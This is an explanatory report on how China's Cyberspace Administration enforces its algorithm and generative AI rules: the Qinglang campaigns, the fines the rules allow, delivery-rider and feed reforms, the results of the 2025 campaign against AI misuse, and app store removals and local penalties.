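The CAC has enforced the rules mostly through campaigns. Every year it runs Qinglang (清朗, "clear and bright"), a series of time-limited campaigns that each target a different set of online problems. Each campaign starts with a notice listing the problems. Companies then inspect themselves and fix what they find, officials check the results, and the CAC often publishes totals of the posts, accounts or products it has dealt with.

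A campaign in 2022 pressed companies to file their algorithms. A second, in the winter of 2024–25, focused on how algorithms treat users and workers. A third, in 2025, targeted the misuse of AI, including services that had not filed. Outside the campaigns, app stores check filing numbers and local offices sometimes penalise companies.

### What penalties do the rules allow?

The fines are small. Under Article 31 of the 2022 Provisions, in DigiChina's translation, a company that fails to file, or files but does not display its number, gets a warning or public criticism and a deadline to correct the problem. If it refuses, or if the case is serious, officials order it to temporarily suspend information updates and fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about US$1,400 to US$14,000). A company that files false materials loses its filing and, in serious cases, faces the same fine.

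The maximum fine is 100,000 yuan, a fiftieth of what Shanghai's Xuhui district has offered companies for filing a model. For a large platform, a suspension of updates is the greater threat, because a news feed or shopping app is of little use without them.

The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (AGORA, 2023) set no fines of their own. Article 21 refers officials to existing laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law. Where those laws do not cover a violation, officials can warn a company, criticise it publicly or order corrections, and they can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious. If a service from abroad breaks the rules, the CAC can have it blocked.

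### The 2022 campaign

On 8 April 2022, five weeks after the registry opened, the CAC sent its provincial offices a notice about a campaign that would run until early December. The English version, DigiChina's *Notice on Conducting the ‘Clear 2022 Comprehensive Governance of Algorithms’ Special Action* (2022), lists five tasks:

- Companies review their algorithms against the 2022 Provisions and fix any problems.
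- A joint team led by the CAC inspects some companies on site, and local offices may inspect others.
- Local offices get companies to file.
- Companies appoint staff and set up internal rules for algorithm security.
- Officials set deadlines for correcting problems and punish violations.

The inspections were to focus on large platforms with a strong influence on public opinion. The CAC also warned its officials not to leak information or favour "relatives and friends".

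Local offices had orders to explain who must file, what to submit and where to ask questions, and then to press companies to submit promptly. Those orders gave the offices little reason to interpret the legal test narrowly, which may explain why the first list was broader than Linklaters expected.

The registry grew more than sevenfold between August 2022 and January 2023, just after the campaign ended. The campaign probably sped this up, but many of these companies would have filed anyway, because the legal duty to file was only weeks old when the campaign began. The notice set no target for the number of filings.

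### The 2024–25 algorithm campaign

On 24 November 2024, the CAC, the industry ministry, the police ministry and the market regulator announced a campaign on what algorithms do to the people who use them or work under them. Its main targets were:

- "information cocoons", feeds that show people only more of what they already like
- manipulated rankings, such as trending lists
- harm to delivery workers and other gig workers, for example through unrealistic delivery times
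- price discrimination, in which a platform uses customers' data to charge some of them more for the same product

The Standard's *China launches campaign to enhance governance over algorithm issues* describes a three-stage campaign. Companies had until 31 December to inspect themselves and correct any problems, officials would verify the results in January, and an assessment of how well the measures worked would finish by 14 February 2025. Users could also report problems through a complaint channel.

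Companies received a checklist with the notice. 蔡 goes through it item by item in *“清朗行动”视角下的算法合规路径与实务参考*, a guide from the law firm Guantao. Much of the checklist is specific. Users must be able to skip the screen that asks for their interests, see the interest tags used for their feed, and switch personalisation off without constant pop-up prompts to turn it back on. A platform with a trending list must explain the ranking with examples and keep logs of each ranking and the data behind its "heat" score. These logs would let officials, but not the public, answer some of the questions that Weibo's public filing left open.

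The pricing items are harder to check. Every customer must see the same original price, but 蔡 points out that platforms now vary prices mostly through coupons. Sending parents a coupon for baby products is normally acceptable, but giving some of them a smaller discount because they earn more could count as discrimination. To tell the difference, an inspector would have to understand how the platform selects customers.

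Investors did not expect the campaign to cost much. On the first trading day after the announcement, shares in Meituan fell 3.0% and shares in the shopping platform JD.com fell 2.8%, but an index of technology shares in Hong Kong fell only 0.3% (Lim, 2024, *Beijing's internet censors have a new target*).

#### What changed for delivery workers

Meituan responded just before the self-inspection deadline. TechNode's *Meituan addresses rider conditions with pledge to end delivery time penalties* (2024) reported eight pledges on 30 December, including pledges to disclose information about its algorithms regularly and to replace fines for late deliveries with a system in which riders earn points by the end of 2025. The company had already made this change for one class of riders in 80 cities. Earlier that month, Meituan and its rival Ele.me had introduced tools that alert or log out couriers who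 work very long hours.

The other platforms took longer. According to Sixth Tone's *Never Too Late* (2025), Ele.me signed an agreement with its riders in September 2025 to phase out late fines, and JD.com began a trial in 25 cities in October. JD.com still deducts points from a late rider's "service score", and deducts more for longer delays, so whether riders are better off depends on how the score affects their later orders and pay.

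Taobao's instant delivery service also revised its algorithm in 2025. City News Service reported that rider representatives took part, along with Shanghai's police, internet regulator and social work department.

The campaign was not the only cause of these changes. Ele.me had been reminding riders to rest since August 2024, three months before the campaign, according to *Growing Challenges of Internet Platforms Spur Calls for Reform* (Guan, Sun and Bao, 2025). But the timing of Meituan's pledges suggests that the campaign at least gave companies a deadline for announcing changes.

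#### What changed in feeds and rankings

Content platforms mostly added user controls. Douyin now lets users review their recent viewing and adjust their preferences, and the lifestyle app Xiaohongshu has added a similar tool and an "Explore More" button (Dou, *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms*, May 2025). The video app Kuaishou promised to explain its algorithms in plain language and to spend 1 billion yuan in cash promoting "positive" content. However, Sixth Tone's *Positive Spin* found that some users were sceptical because the platforms' disclosures were vague.

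In August 2025, Beijing's internet regulator ordered platforms to publish the basic principles, aims and workings of their algorithms. MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator in Beijing tells platforms to disclose algorithm rules* (2025) names Douyin, Kuaishou, Baidu, Weibo, Meituan and the ride-hailing company Didi as the first to comply. Article 16 of the 2022 Provisions had required this disclosure since March 2022, so the order suggests that the companies had not been complying properly. It also put the explanations in one place, on the regulator's WeChat account.

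In September 2025, the CAC took action against Weibo and Kuaishou because celebrity gossip and trivia dominated their trending lists, according to Li (2025), in *Cyberspace body criticizes platforms for harming online environment*. This does not prove that the earlier campaign failed, since gossip can dominate a list that nobody has manipulated. The CAC wants trending lists to be free of manipulation but also to promote approved content, and these aims can conflict.

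#### Did the changes last?

No independent study seems to have measured feeds, prices or riders' pay before and after the campaign. Pi and colleagues explicitly chose not to assess whether the registry works. Almost all the evidence comes from the regulator and from companies that want to satisfy it.

The CAC's admissions of failure are more convincing than its claims of success, because it has little reason to invent failures. When it announced the new controls in May 2025, one of its officials said that feeds still fell short of public expectations and complained about ineffective use of the features and low-quality recommendations. A year later, Xinhua's *China pledges to step up algorithm governance on lifestyle service platforms* (2026) reported that platforms had largely ended fines for late deliveries, but that the CAC still saw "selective rectification" and companies that would not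 act until their competitors did. Their reluctance is understandable, since a delivery app that relaxes its deadlines alone may lose customers to faster rivals.

The end of fines for lateness is the best-supported change, because journalists tracked it from city to city for almost a year. The evidence that pricing changed is much weaker. In 2026, more than a year after the campaign targeted the practice, the platforms were again promising not to charge people different prices based on their browsing history or purchasing power.

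### The 2025 campaign against AI misuse

On 30 April 2025 the CAC began a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI. According to Wininger's translation in *China Launches Special Campaign*, the first phase targeted AI tools and the companies behind them, and the second targeted uses of AI such as spreading rumours, making pornography, impersonating others and running fake accounts.

The first item on the campaign's list covered services that had not completed a filing or registration, "one-click undressing" tools, and the cloning of people's faces or voices without consent. The first phase also targeted tutorials for making deepfakes, illegally obtained training data, weak content filters and missing labels on AI-generated content. A filing number did not protect a company from the campaign, because the CAC also targeted approved products that answered medical or financial questions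 without special safeguards.

The CAC published results for the first phase on 20 June. The table shows them alongside figures that Shanghai released about a week earlier. The data come from Jiang's *Cyberspace body handles over 3,500 violations involving AI-related products* (2025) and TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025).

| What officials counted | China | Shanghai |
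|---|---|---|
| Products | Over 3,500 AI products dealt with | About 2,700 AI agents removed |
| Content | Over 960,000 items removed | Over 820,000 posts removed |
| Accounts | Over 3,700 dealt with | Over 1,400 penalised |

The national count of "products" includes mini-programs, web applications and AI agents, according to CGTN's *China tackles over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025). If the national totals include Shanghai's, that city accounts for about 77% of the products and 85% of the content. Shanghai oversees some very large platforms, including Xiaohongshu, the video site Bilibili and Pinduoduo's owner, PDD, but offices also count different things. Platforms in Zhejiang reported clearing or intercepting 25.5 million items, more than 26 times the national total, apparently because they included users' queries, while Beijing's regulator reported handling 26 complaints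 from a new reporting channel.

The CAC has not said how many of the 3,500 products faced action for not filing, and its total also covers undressing apps and voice cloners. The best hint comes from Shanghai, where TechNode reports that only three services had faced penalties for failing to meet filing or registration requirements. More services may have faced action, because officials can have an unfiled product removed without formally penalising anyone. Still, the low figure suggests that most of the 2,700 agents disappeared for other reasons, or that officials saw no need for a formal penalty.

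The totals also don't show whether the campaign reduced harmful content, because they count what was removed, not how much remains. The Shanghai Administration for Market Regulation's *对市十六届人大四次会议第0462号代表建议的答复*, a reply to a member of the city's legislature, repeats the city's figures and attributes the removals to 15 platforms acting under official guidance. It nevertheless concludes that illegal AI content was "significantly reduced".

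MLex's *China's financial hub details AI cleanup under Beijing's enforcement drive* (2026) reports that platforms in Shanghai removed or blocked more than 4.87 million items between 13 May and 26 June 2026. That is about six times the 2025 figure over a similar number of weeks. The increase may reflect far more illegal content or better detection by the platforms. The 2026 campaign also checked again whether large models had completed the required procedures, as China's State Council announced at the campaign's launch.

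### App stores and local penalties

App stores do much of the routine enforcement. Article 13 of the deep synthesis rules, *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (AGORA, 2022), requires them to check an app's security assessment and filing. If something is missing, they must take action, such as refusing to list the app, suspending it or removing it. Major stores began these checks in 2023, according to Mondaq's *Deciphering the AIGC Compliance Blueprint*. Pi and colleagues report that some have since removed apps that did not comply.

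Article 26 of the 2022 Provisions requires providers to display their filing number, and Article 19 of the deep synthesis rules repeats this duty for generative services. Displaying the number supports these checks because anyone can compare it with the CAC's lists.

For a company that depends on app stores, losing its listing is probably worse than the fine. Removing apps is also easier for officials, who can send a few stores a list instead of pursuing each developer. In November 2025, Shanghai's regulator told local app stores to remove 54 apps, according to MLex's *Shanghai tightens AI enforcement, echoing Chinese government's broader crackdown* (2025).

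Websites can avoid these checks because they don't need an app store, and several of the published penalties concern websites. In mid-2024, the CAC's Chongqing office named the Nanchuan District Rongcheng Network Technology Studio, which ran more than ten websites, for offering ChatGPT "without going through a safety assessment". That ground matches Article 17 of the Interim Measures. Feng reported in *China names and shames agents offering unauthorised access to ChatGPT* that officials summoned the studio's representatives and ordered them to disable access immediately. Officials had punished several other website operators for similar offences in the first half of that year.

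As part of the action that removed the 54 apps, the Shanghai regulator also penalised three sites that had refused to change their practices. These may be the three services it had reported in June. Such a refusal can be a legal ground for suspending a service.

Regulators have based other local cases partly or wholly on the Cybersecurity Law. MLex's *China's Chongqing penalizes AI providers for illegal generative services, content violations* reports that the city's regulators penalised four providers under that law and the generative AI rules. In December 2025, officials in Chongqing's Rongchang district penalised an AI platform whose chat function had produced banned content. According to MLex's *Chinese AI platform penalized for cybersecurity lapses, illegal content* (2025), the operator had not set up the required security and content moderation systems.
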